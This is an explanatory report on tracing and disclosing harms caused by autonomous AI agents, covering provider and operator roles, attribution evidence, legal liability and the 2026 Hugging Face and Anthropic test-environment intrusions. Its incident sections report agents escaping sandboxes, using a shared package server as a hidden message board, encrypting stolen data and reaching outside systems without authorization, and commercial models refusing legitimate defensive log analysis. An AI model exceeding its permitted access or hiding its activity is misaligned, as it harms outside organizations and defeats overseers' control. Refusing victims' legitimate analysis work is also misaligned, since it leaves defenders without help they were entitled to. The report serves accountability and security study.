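# Attributing and disclosing harms caused by autonomous AI agents across organizations

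## AI agents and the organizations behind them

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools, with little or no human direction at each step. Companies use agents to write and run code, fill in web forms, answer customers and update business records. Many of these actions have effects outside the company that runs the agent, so they can harm people and organizations that have never dealt with that company. An agent might flood a stranger's server with requests or publish a false accusation. Tracing such a harm to its source is hard, mainly because several companies are usually involved in building and running one agent, and each keeps different records.

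Definitions of AI agents differ in their details. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy, and reserves "agentic AI" for several agents working together. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) required each of the 30 prominent products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* to work with minimal oversight, handle vague instructions, make at least three tool calls on its own from a high-level request, and have write access to a computer. Write access makes agents a problem for outsiders because an agent can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot usually does harm when a person acts on what it wrote.

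### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is built around a language model, which can only take in text and return text. Ordinary software around the model, often called a harness, turns its text into actions. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the agent as a wrapper that coordinates a model from one provider with tools from independent services.

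*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The harness collects the conversation so far, the user's location from stored memory, and descriptions of the available tools, in this case a weather service and a spreadsheet program. It sends all this to the model, which outputs the name of a tool and the inputs for it. The harness calls the weather service, adds the reply to the list of messages, and sends the longer list back to the model. The model's next output is a request to write the figures to a file. The loop continues until the model returns a final answer.

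In this loop, the harness, not the model, contacts the weather service from whatever machine the harness runs on. The weather service receives an ordinary request with no trace of a model in it, and the company hosting the model receives text but does not see the request. Most of the difficulty in tracing agents is present even in this harmless example.

Many tools require a login, so an agent also needs credentials such as passwords, keys or digital tokens. It can have its own identity, with limited permissions granted by a person, or it can use that person's login. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls the second arrangement impersonation and treats it as high-risk, because the audit trail then can't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. Agents can also pass part of their authority to other agents, which lengthens the chain that an investigator must follow.

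A session is one continuous run of an agent. The company hosting the model sees a session as a linked series of model calls. An agent may have many sessions open at once.

### Who stands behind an agent

The developer is the organization that trained the model. The model provider hosts the model and records each call to it under a customer's account. The operator sets up the agent and runs it. The affected organization is the outside party whose systems, data or people the agent harms. Laws divide these roles differently. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act distinguishes providers of models, providers of AI systems and deployers. The Act's "model provider" is closer to what this report calls the developer.

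A single company can fill almost all of these roles. In July 2026, an agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agent was running on OpenAI's own models in an internal test, which made OpenAI the developer, provider and operator. Later that month, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, checked its own security tests and found incidents in which the roles were divided. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic supplied the models and instructions, and an outside firm, Irregular, supplied the test environment. A misunderstanding between the two left the environment connected to the internet, and Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three other organizations. The two companies in effect shared the operator's role, and neither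 knew that the connection was open.

Commercial products can involve longer chains of companies. HubSpot, a business software company, sells a tool called Breeze that lets customers configure their own agents, which run on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues describe such an agent as a joint product of the platform and the business using it, with neither side able to fully control or see the other's part. If the agent harmed an outsider, HubSpot, OpenAI and the customer would all have had a role in providing it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) counts whoever issues the initial request as the "user", even if that is another agent.

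A model's provider may not be its developer if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model produces. Anyone can then download and modify the model, and *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) points out that the original developer has no oversight of what happens next. Some operators rent such a model from a hosting company, which then acts as the provider and logs the calls. Others run it on their own machines, so no outside company has a log.

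A victim might have to ask only a few providers, because nearly all of the 30 products in the survey relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. But nine of the products let customers choose among models from different providers, so even a victim who recognized the product might not know whose model it was using. The survey also left out companies' internal systems, such as the agents in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

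### An invented example: firms A and B

Suppose firm A sells kitchen appliances and wants to track its competitors' prices. It sets up an agent on a model that provider P hosts, and instructs it to collect the price of every item in firm B's online shop, retrying whenever a price is missing. Some of B's items are sold out and have no price, so the agent keeps trying. The extra requests slow B's server, and pages start to load incompletely. The agent treats these as pages with missing prices and sends even more requests. By Sunday morning B's shop is offline, though nobody at A intended this and none of its staff are at work.

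*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) includes a misconfigured price monitor of this kind among its examples. Real agents have misbehaved in comparable ways. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions during tests and internal use, and that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

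The table shows what each party in the example can learn from its own position. The last row applies if a company other than P trained the model.

| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Firm B, the affected organization | The requests, their times and network addresses, any account used on B's site, the damage | The model, its provider, the session and account behind the requests, A's instructions |
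| Firm A, the operator | Its instructions, software, tools and credentials; the agent's activity, if A keeps a log | The condition of B's server, beyond the replies that reach the agent |
| Provider P | The text entering and leaving the model at each call, with the time, session and account | The requests that reached B, A's software and tools, any changes A's software made to text before sending it |
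| Developer, if not P | How it trained and tested the model | Calls to copies hosted elsewhere, and the accounts behind them |

B can prove the harm but cannot identify who caused it. P can identify an account but has no reason to examine it, because the session looks like one routine price check among many. P may not see unusual traffic either. A single model output can tell A's software to fetch the whole catalogue, and if the software also handles retries, B may receive thousands of requests while P logs a handful of calls. Only A has both the agent's instructions and the means to stop it, and A may not know that anything has gone wrong.

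So the evidence is complete only when at least two organizations combine their records, matching B's times and addresses with either P's log or A's. Chocron and colleagues call the difference between the outside view and the provider's view the observability gap. They propose connecting the two views by placing a distinctive signal in content that the agent will read, so that the provider can search for it. Other companies may also hold evidence. If A rents its machines, the network address leads B to a cloud company, and only that company knows which customer was using the address.

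Agents often don't disclose whose they are. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the product was an AI for 21 of the 30 products they studied, and six products explicitly presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. If A's agent had identified A, B could have telephoned A on Sunday morning without involving P. B would still have needed A's records to learn why the requests came, and those may be in poor order. *Acting with AI* (2026), which works through the case of an agent alleged to have published a personal attack without human review, describes the evidence as likely to be scattered across configuration files, scheduled tasks, drafts, prompts and platform logs.

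The same division appeared in the real intrusions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported more than 17,000 recorded events, but the company did not know which model had produced them. In the Anthropic cases, by contrast, Anthropic found the break-ins by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs, and the two affected organizations it managed to reach had not noticed them.

### Human attackers, and what agents change

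None of this is unique to AI. When a human intruder works through a rented server, the victim has an IP address, the hosting company has a customer record and perhaps a bank has a payment record, and somebody has to put these together. Chocron and colleagues write that agents "are not inherently more anonymous than humans", and that existing methods of investigation are good enough for a single incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary from a network-security monitoring group, similarly says that the intruder's moves in the Hugging Face case were familiar, but its speed and autonomy were new.

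AI agents can help a victim analyze its own records faster, but they do not remove the delays in matching those records with a provider's. Hugging Face faced many thousands of actions over a weekend, and it used AI agents to do in hours the log analysis that would usually take days. To match a victim's records with a provider's, one organization must still find the right other organization and persuade it to look. If the other organization will not cooperate voluntarily, this requires a legal process, and the agent under investigation can do a great deal during these delays.

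Chocron and colleagues worry more about the number of incidents. One operator can run many agents at once, one task can start several sessions, and each incident now requires its own investigation across several organizations. Their evidence that investigators will fall behind is partly an analogy to the public catalogue of software flaws. Submissions to the catalogue rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the US standards agency that adds detail to the entries could not keep up even after a record year. This shows that manual review can fall behind as volume grows, but it doesn't measure how many agent incidents go untraced, so the size of the backlog to expect remains a guess.

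Harm by AI agents differs most from ordinary crime when no operator intended it. Investigators of a human intrusion can ask who wanted it, but nobody wanted the harm in the case of firms A and B. The same is true in another of Chocron and colleagues' examples, in which a company tells an agent to reduce cancellations and the agent, finding that guilt-laden messages work, escalates to harassing customers. A careless operator has less reason to hide than a criminal does, and would probably switch the agent off if told about the harm. But an operator that does not know about it cannot come forward, so someone outside has to tell the operator.

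Some agents are still run by deliberate attackers. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code to run an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets. Such attackers, like honest operators, rent hosted models because the models are capable and easy to access. The provider also logs their calls against an account, but that account may be under a false name, which would make it a weaker lead than firm A's.

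### Incident, vulnerability, attribution and disclosure

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, such as the failure of B's shop, although databases and laws differ on what counts. A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit, whether or not it has hurt anyone. B's server had one if it accepted unlimited requests from a single visitor. Attribution means establishing, with a stated level of confidence, which session, account, operator, model and developer were behind an observed act. Disclosure means telling another organization, or the public, about an incident or a vulnerability.

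Disclosing an incident, attributing it and reporting a software flaw can each happen without the others. Hugging Face disclosed its incident on July 16, 2026, before anyone had publicly attributed it, and OpenAI named its own models five days later. OpenAI also reported a previously unknown flaw to the maker of the software through which its models had reached the internet. The maker would have needed that report even if the models had never reached Hugging Face.

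## What it means to attribute a harm to an agent

A full answer to who took firm B's shop offline has six parts: whether an agent made the requests, which model it ran on, which session it ran in, which account it used, which operator it acted for, and who trained the model. Each part needs different evidence, and B can be certain of one without knowing the next.

| Finding | Evidence that supports it | What it leaves open |
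|---|---|---|
| An agent did it | Actions that adapt to each reply at great speed; the attacking software itself, if someone recovers it | Which model chose the actions, and how closely a person directed them |
| The model | The operator's configuration; a provider's log containing the same actions | Which of the model's many sessions it was |
| The session | Model outputs that match the victim's records in time and content | Whether other sessions took part |
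| The account | The key or login attached to the session's calls | Whether the account's owner was the one using it |
| The operator | Payment records, the machine that ran the harness, the agent's instructions | Whether the operator intended the act or knew of it |
| The developer | The provider's record of the model it served; comparison with published models | Whether anyone altered the model after its release |

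An investigation does not have to follow this order. If someone at firm A calls B to apologize, B knows the operator before anyone has looked for a session.

It is easy to misidentify the operator behind an account, because criminals use other people's accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, who stole a victim's keys to AI services. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, and broke into a French retail chain. A log of the calls made with that key would have pointed to its owner.

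The machine an agent runs on can mislead in the same way. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes an attacker who took over an organization's cloud systems and ran a group of attacking agents from them. Tracing the network addresses would have led to another victim. A model's name usually identifies its developer, but it doesn't show that the developer had any control over the agent. If the weights are public, someone else may have retrained the model.

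### What a victim can infer from its own traces

An affected organization can usually establish what happened, when, and from which network addresses. It can sometimes also tell from how the requests change that an agent was involved. A simple script sends the same requests however the target replies, but *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes attack tools that change tactics in response.

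These signs can mislead. A skilled person with good scripts can also be fast and adaptable, and so be mistaken for an agent. Firm B might make the opposite mistake and attribute the requests to a plain script, because A's software handled the retries without consulting the model.

Traces also don't show how much a person was directing the agent. In most of the cyber operations that Anthropic reported, people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, while AI carried out or coordinated the attack, which is the only part the victim sees. Learning that an agent was involved doesn't narrow the list of suspects much either. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, assumes that every attacker now uses AI in some way, according to ITPro.

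A victim usually cannot identify the model, session or account behind an attack, as was the case for Hugging Face. Its best chance of doing so is if the attacker leaves behind evidence such as code or a configuration file.

### Google's report on an automated attack

Investigators learn much more when they can examine the attacker's own machine. On November 16, 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers who had automated every step from finding a software flaw to breaking in. Google's analysts believe it was the first attack of this kind with no human involved at any stage. Markovic reports that the evidence came from an exposed server the attackers used to prepare their operations. The server held data stolen from victims and a program called exploit_agent, which linked several agents and could call both leading commercial models and locally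 run ones.

This evidence establishes some of the six findings but offers little support for others. It is almost certain that agents did the work, because the investigators had the software. But the software could use several models, so having it does not establish which one was behind a particular break-in. A configuration file had a place for keys to hosted models, and a provider could trace a genuine key to an account. The local models have no provider with logs to search.

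There is little public evidence about the operator. Otto (2026) writes in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the attribution rests on Russian-language comments in the code. The stolen data suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google named no group or state, and the comments support little more than "Russian-speaking", since many people outside Russia write Russian.

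Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) relies on similar evidence when it treats AI-generated comments in Simplified Chinese as a hint of an operator's origin. Such comments are some evidence because a model probably writes them in the language of the person prompting it. But a model will write comments in whatever language its user requests, so an attacker can easily plant a false clue. The Google case is somewhat stronger because one comment was an instruction to the user about where to enter the keys, which is useful only if the operator can read it.

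### Whether technique still identifies attackers

Investigators have long identified attackers partly by their habits, such as the tools they prefer and the order in which they work. If many attackers leave these choices to the same model, the patterns in the traces they leave may come from the model rather than from any of the attackers.

Anthropic's investigators no longer consider sophistication a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. In November 2025 they documented a new way of working in a suspected state campaign, and by September 2026 it had spread to every class of attacker they investigated. Anyone can download free software that reproduces much of it, and Markovic reports that criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups have experimented with the same kinds of tools. Tools also change faster. One Russian espionage operation used agents to rebuild its malicious software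 whenever a security product recognized it, which makes a match with an older sample less likely.

Yet Anthropic identified many of its attackers in some detail. It considers the Russian operation consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a known espionage group. One operator spoke Russian and used a recognizable handle, and the targets centered on Ukraine and military drones. A French-speaking criminal exposed the address of one of their servers. Although the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used different tools, Anthropic concluded that they belonged to one operation because their approaches and aims matched.

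The argument is right about skill and particular tools, but targets, language and carelessness still differ between attackers who share a model. It is less clear how much these differences help a victim. Anthropic could read the attackers' sessions, which a victim cannot do. A company also tends to publish the cases it has solved, so Anthropic's report doesn't show how often identification fails. Google found that the new attack tools leave conspicuous traces because they favor speed over stealth. Those traces make an attack easier to notice, but may identify only the tool when many groups use it.

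### Cause and legal responsibility

Even with all six findings, B would not know why the agent behaved as it did. There are at least four possible causes:

- **Instruction:** someone at A told the agent to overwhelm B's server.
- **Misconfiguration:** A set no limit on retries, as in the original example.
- **Hijacking:** a web page that the agent read contained text telling it to keep sending requests. This works because models do not reliably separate their operator's instructions from instructions in the material they read.
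- **The model's own conduct:** nothing in the instructions or the pages called for the flood, and the model chose it as a means to its task.

B's server would receive the same requests in every case. To tell the causes apart, an investigator needs A's instructions and settings, and a copy of everything the agent read. The model's own conduct is the hardest cause to establish, because the investigator must first rule out the others. Causes can also combine. In the original example, the missing limit did harm only because the agent also misread half-loaded pages.

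Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, separate cause from responsibility and offer a formula for each. They measure a party's causal contribution as a difference between two probabilities:

contribution = P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, if the party's decisions are removed)

Suppose A bought its harness from a supplier whose default settings allowed unlimited retries, and B's shop had a 90% chance of failing as a result. Without A's instruction to keep retrying, the chance would have been 10%, so A's contribution is 0.8. If the supplier had set a sensible default, the chance would have been 5%, so the supplier's contribution is 0.85. These contributions add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of the blame. The sum exceeds 1 because either company could have prevented most of the risk on its own.

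Hu and colleagues add a test of foreseeability to determine each party's share of responsibility. A party is responsible in proportion to its contribution, but only if a reasonably informed actor in its role should have expected the harm. If both companies should have expected it, and nobody else bears any responsibility, A's share is about 48% and the supplier's about 52%. If the supplier could not have expected it, the supplier's share is zero. Any remaining responsibility falls on institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards or monitoring, but did not.

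The formula shows why checking each component separately can miss a harm. A's instruction and the default were unsafe only in combination, so a different instruction or a better default would have prevented the harm. But nobody can observe what would have happened without a party's decisions. Hu and colleagues call their measure "a theoretical anchor" and suggest estimating it from logs and controlled replays, which is possible only if somebody kept the logs. What a supplier should have expected is also a matter of judgment, and a court would have to decide it in a lawsuit.

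OpenAI had already said that the models behind the Hugging Face intrusion were its own, so the dispute is about responsibility. In November 2026 California sued the company. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the description of the AI as "rogue". It alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to order it to make changes and give up related profits. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

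### When an agent obeys the wrong person

Investigators can identify an agent's operator correctly and still miss the person who gave the harmful instruction. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied six agents in a live laboratory setting for two weeks. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus. Each agent had its own virtual machine, with email, persistent memory and the ability to run commands, and people talked to it through the chat service Discord. Each also had an owner who set it up and controlled its permissions. Twenty researchers tried to make the agents fail, sometimes by impersonating other people.

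The agents followed some instructions from people who were not their owners. In one of the eleven main case studies, someone posed as an agent's owner. Shapira and colleagues list identity spoofing among the weaknesses they found and warn against treating a displayed name as proof of authority. If an impostor's instruction harmed an outsider, the records would correctly lead to the owner's agent and machine. To find the impostor, an investigator would also need the chat service's record of which account sent the message.

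Responsibility was divided even when no impostor was involved. The owner shaped an agent's behavior through instruction files and permissions, and the model's provider shaped it through training and built-in limits. The agent could also edit its own operating instructions. Shapira and colleagues leave open who should answer for harms that arise this way. They were looking for failures that can happen, so their study doesn't show how common such failures are. People also initiated most of the agents' actions, so the study is a poor guide to agents that run unattended.

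### Counting agents

The discussion so far has mostly treated "the agent" as one thing, but Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that the law will often be unable to tell how many agents there were. In their invented example, a homeowner lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. The logs show an agent that called itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", which nobody claims, and the small agents no longer exist.

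Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity ties each action of an AI to a human who may have to answer for it, much as banks must identify their customers. It corresponds roughly to the operator in the table above. Thick identity divides AI systems into distinct, lasting agents with coherent goals, which makes it possible to penalize the agent that misbehaved.

Arbel and colleagues think thick identity is necessary because the people behind an agent often can't predict or watch what it does. If an employee commits murder, a law that could punish only the employer would give the employee little reason to refrain. The penalty must also reach the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If each twin is equally happy when the other succeeds,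 only punishing both will work. So the law would have to use goals to decide what counts as one agent, however many programs are involved.

AI systems make that line hard to draw. Seventeen copies might count as one agent or seventeen, and a group may combine models from several companies. An agent's weights, instructions and memories can be replaced piece by piece until nothing of the original remains. Some agents exist only for the length of a task. When an agent splits into two copies, either could be considered the original. Researchers can't yet read a model's goals from its weights, so they must infer them from behavior, and different goals may produce the same behavior. Even an investigator looking only for the human operator faces some of these problems, because every copy or subagent may add another session to find.

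Their remedy is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company run by AIs and owned by identified humans. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. When it is set up, an AI receives a secret cryptographic key that gives full control. That AI can issue tokens that give others limited powers. For example, one copy may view settings but not change them, while another may spend up to $100. A bank or supplier checks the token before accepting an instruction. If something goes wrong, an investigator traces the token back through each delegation to the key, the A-corp and its owners, without having to decide how many agents there were.

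Thick identity is supposed to emerge from incentives. AIs need money and computing power to pursue their goals, and an A-corp that causes harm can lose both. The AIs that hold the key should therefore share control only with AIs whose goals match theirs, and A-corps that choose badly should run out of resources and fail. This part of the proposal depends heavily on an analogy with human firms. Arbel and colleagues built a simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives, but responding to a penalty doesn't show that they can form stable organizations.

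Other legal scholars disagree with giving AI this role. Jack Balkin holds that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. Arbel and colleagues answer that human liability can't deter harms that no human could practicably have prevented. Lynn LoPucki favors banning businesses run by algorithms. He expects such businesses to be useful mostly for crime and to move to lenient countries. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could require A-corps as a condition of access to US markets and computing power. Maarten Herbosch argues that agents still need too much human guidance to justify treating them as legal persons, but Arbel and colleagues consider that observation already dated.

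Arbel and colleagues also favor limited liability, under which owners normally lose no more than they invested. A victim might then win a case against an A-corp that has too little money to pay. They point out that courts can already make owners pay from their personal assets when a company is underfunded or a cover for fraud, and they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it. They also discuss broader dangers, including AIs that behave well only until they have enough power and humans gradually losing control to AI-run companies.

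Tokens also identify an agent only where someone checks them, which is a more immediate problem for the harms in this report. A bank can refuse a payment that lacks a token, but anyone can send requests to B's website, and an intruder can exploit a flaw without asking for permission. Arbel and colleagues expect agents outside the system to lack money and computing power, but the attacker in ITPro's account took over someone else's machines. The proposal also treats whatever an AI does with an A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's own act. A thief with the key could therefore make the A-corp liable while the court still didn't know who had caused the harm.

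### From attribution to accountability

Much of the case for better tracing depends on the idea that it will make someone answer for the harm. The argument needs four premises:

1. A link exists. Some record connects the act to a person or organization.
2. The link is unique. It picks out one party and excludes the others.
3. The link survives deception. It holds even if someone has tried to erase or fake it.
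4. Someone can act on it. A victim, company or court can stop the agent, or make the responsible party pay or change.

Uniqueness, as stated, is sometimes a stricter requirement than the law imposes. Arbel and colleagues cite a Brazilian paternity case in which a DNA test couldn't tell which of two identical twins was the father and neither would admit it. The court ordered both to pay child support. Courts can also hold a company liable without knowing which employee was at fault. But holding a group liable is fair only if the whole group has some responsibility, and an investigator who can't narrow the list below "everyone who uses this model" hasn't identified such a group.

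If a stranger's web page deceives and hijacks an agent run by operator A, the resulting harm can be traced to a single operator, A, but not to the page's author. Tracing it to A is still useful because A can switch the agent off. A may also bear some responsibility for giving broad powers to an agent that reads strangers' text. To identify the author, an investigator would need records from whoever hosts the page.

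When a thief takes over a customer's installed agent, the agent's calls still appear under the customer's account. The calls can be traced to a single operator, but it is the wrong one. The provider can nevertheless stop the attack by cancelling the customer's credentials. Holding the thief liable requires different evidence, such as where the logins came from or where the stolen data went.

An operator might run a group of agents on two companies' models, using one to choose targets and the other to write the requests. Each provider is linked to half of the act, and neither half may look harmful by itself. The act can't be attributed to a single model or session, but it may be attributable to a single operator if both accounts carry the same name. Using two false names would prevent this. Either provider can close the operator's account with it, but the operator may replace that provider's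 model with another.

When an agent runs on a self-hosted open-weight model, no provider has a log, so any link must come from network addresses, payments or the machine itself. Google's investigators found such a machine because the attackers had left it exposed, but investigators can't count on that. Traces of the model might still identify its developer, but they wouldn't show which of the people who downloaded the weights ran it, and the developer can't switch off downloaded copies. A victim might sue the developer anyway, as the only party they can locate. This would hold the developer accountable for releasing the model, which is different from being responsible for the attack.

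An attacker can frame an innocent developer by making an agent introduce itself under the developer's name, or by planting that name in the agent's code. Three premises of attribution then hold: the link exists, is unique and leads to a company that a court can reach. The fourth, that the link resists deception, fails. This makes the other three harmful, because the penalty falls on the wrong party and the search for the right one may end. The developer can search its logs and report that it found nothing, but a search by the accused company is weak evidence, especially if copies of the model run elsewhere. The developer needs records that an outsider can check. A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake than a name, as long as nobody has stolen the key.

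Better tracing can't fix every failure to act. As Arbel and colleagues note, the responsible person may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. But stopping an agent takes much less evidence than punishing someone. A provider that has matched a session to an attack can suspend the account within minutes and restore it later if the match was wrong. It doesn't need to know whether the user was the owner or a thief, or whether the model was following instructions. A court needs to know much more before it awards damages, and it can't easily undo a mistake.

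## How the agent intrusions of 2026 were traced

In two investigations in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face had to trace a break-in to the sessions behind it, and Anthropic had to identify the organizations that its own sessions had harmed.

### What Hugging Face could establish alone

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it had established only one of the six findings, that an agent had carried it out. It thought the harness resembled software built for security research. Hugging Face could not tell whether the model was a hosted one that the attacker had jailbroken or an open-weight one without safety rules, so it did not know whether any provider had logs to search.

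Hugging Face had more evidence than most victims do because its staff retrieved some of the agent's own logs while fighting the intrusion. The logs came from a machine elsewhere that the agent had taken over and used to run the attack, a code-testing service that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. Hugging Face used them as the basis of *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, the full timeline it published on July 27. Schneier (2026) reprints the timeline's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from July 9 to July 13, grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, and matched them with records from its own platform.

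The logs were hard to read because the agent had encrypted most of what it sent. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face found the rest after working out the agent's encoding. The agent took 44% of its actions on a single Saturday, July 11. Several of Hugging Face's security systems raised alerts during the attack, but nobody ranked them highly enough or connected them in time to recognize a single intrusion.

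Some of the evidence pointed toward an AI company. The only customer content the agent reached was five datasets that seem to contain problems and solutions from ExploitGym and CyberGym, two sets of hacking tasks for testing AI models. Few people would have a reason to steal these unless they or their model were being tested on them. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote that his company had suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. But sophistication alone is weak evidence, and the July 16 disclosure named no suspect.

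### Why commercial models refused to help

Reconstructing 17,600 actions by hand was impractical, so Hugging Face turned to AI models. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work on safety grounds.

An investigator analyzing an attack has to give the model large amounts of real attack code and ask what it does. An attacker who wants to improve the code might send much the same request. The providers' filters could not distinguish the two requests, and according to noze they treated analyzing an exploit as if it were launching one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own machines and used to decode most of the agent's encrypted material. Running the model locally also kept the logs,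 which contained stolen credentials, inside the company.

SANS, a security training organization, expects security chiefs to recognize this problem before any other part of the incident. Hugging Face could get around it within hours because it had the staff and hardware to run a large model. A smaller victim might have had to read the logs by hand or wait for an outside firm. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a local model before they need one, but it does not want providers to drop their safeguards. Providers could also exempt defenders from some filters, but anyone can claim to be a victim, so providers would have to check, and a company under attack has little time to apply.

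The refusals slowed the reconstruction, but there is no sign that they were the reason Hugging Face could not attribute the intrusion. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 to work out what the agent had done, but the logs did not show which model had chosen the actions.

### The signals OpenAI missed

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym on its own models with safeguards turned off to measure what they could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no open route to the internet. The sandboxes shared access to Artifactory, a JFrog program that supplied agents with software packages. Agents discovered that they could leave notes for each other there, and later that they could use it to reach the internet.

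In a technical report published on August 26, OpenAI describes three occasions on which its staff saw part of this before the attack on Hugging Face:

- **May 26:** An internal team noticed an agent using the improvised message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop.
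- **July 5:** After heavy agent activity knocked Artifactory offline, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, revoked credentials and, the next day, reported a flaw to JFrog. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not appreciate the importance of the message board in early July. The company had ample evidence by then. Its staff had connected the scanning to a particular test eleven days before the agents got out again. Hugging Face never made such a connection from its side.

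OpenAI's later investigation also found an earlier incident involving Hugging Face. On May 26, agents doing unrelated work found six Hugging Face user tokens that were already exposed on the internet. They used these people's accounts to create a repository and host a small relay on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion, which happened seven weeks later. It did not disclose the May incident publicly until August.

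OpenAI has since expanded a system that monitors models' written reasoning. It says the system would have paged its security staff more than a day before the July breach. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. Its staff had also received a warning on June 27 and decided not to act on it.

### How the two investigations met

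On July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents and contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data.

Two days later, at 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. Agents were by then attacking OpenAI's own research systems. The alert prompted OpenAI to search its records, which led to the attribution. It came six days after the Hugging Face intrusion had ended, and OpenAI says the activity that triggered it played no part in that intrusion.

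Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs that evening. They also traced a file that agents had placed on an outside storage platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, to one user's account there. The agents had used the account to store tools and stolen data. On July 20 the responders found Hugging Face credentials among the account's files and asked Hugging Face to rotate (cancel and replace) them. Hugging Face answered that it had already rotated two of them in response to its own break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, identifies this reply as the moment when OpenAI understood that the two incidents were one.

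Hugging Face then supplied two more matches. Its investigators had found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, and they had also found the same account at Organization 1.

None of the three facts would have been conclusive alone. Two intruders can hold the same credential, especially if it has leaked, and OpenAI says only that the first match made it possible that the companies were investigating the same incident. A server name points to its owner, but an attacker could plant one. The staging account belonged to someone whose login had leaked onto the internet, so its owner was the wrong suspect, but the fact that two separate investigations led to the same account was very specific evidence of a link. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for all three matches, and OpenAI could compare them with its agents' own transcripts. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the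 public on July 21.

Once OpenAI had a reason to look, it went from an alert to a match in little more than a day. Most of the delay came earlier, when each company held half of the evidence and neither knew the other half existed. Hugging Face's July 16 post did not include the server name or the staging account. If Hugging Face had found them by then, publishing them might have let someone at OpenAI recognize the company's own server that day, though publishing such details can also warn an attacker and expose an innocent account holder. Because of the delay, ExploitGym runs continued at OpenAI for six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

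### Where the accounts of the timing differ

Reuters, citing four people including Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, reported that OpenAI and Hugging Face first communicated on July 20. OpenAI's report dates the first contact to July 17. Both dates could be right if the July 17 inquiry went through an ordinary customer channel and never reached the people investigating the break-in. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained several inaccuracies but, according to Fox Business, did not specify them.

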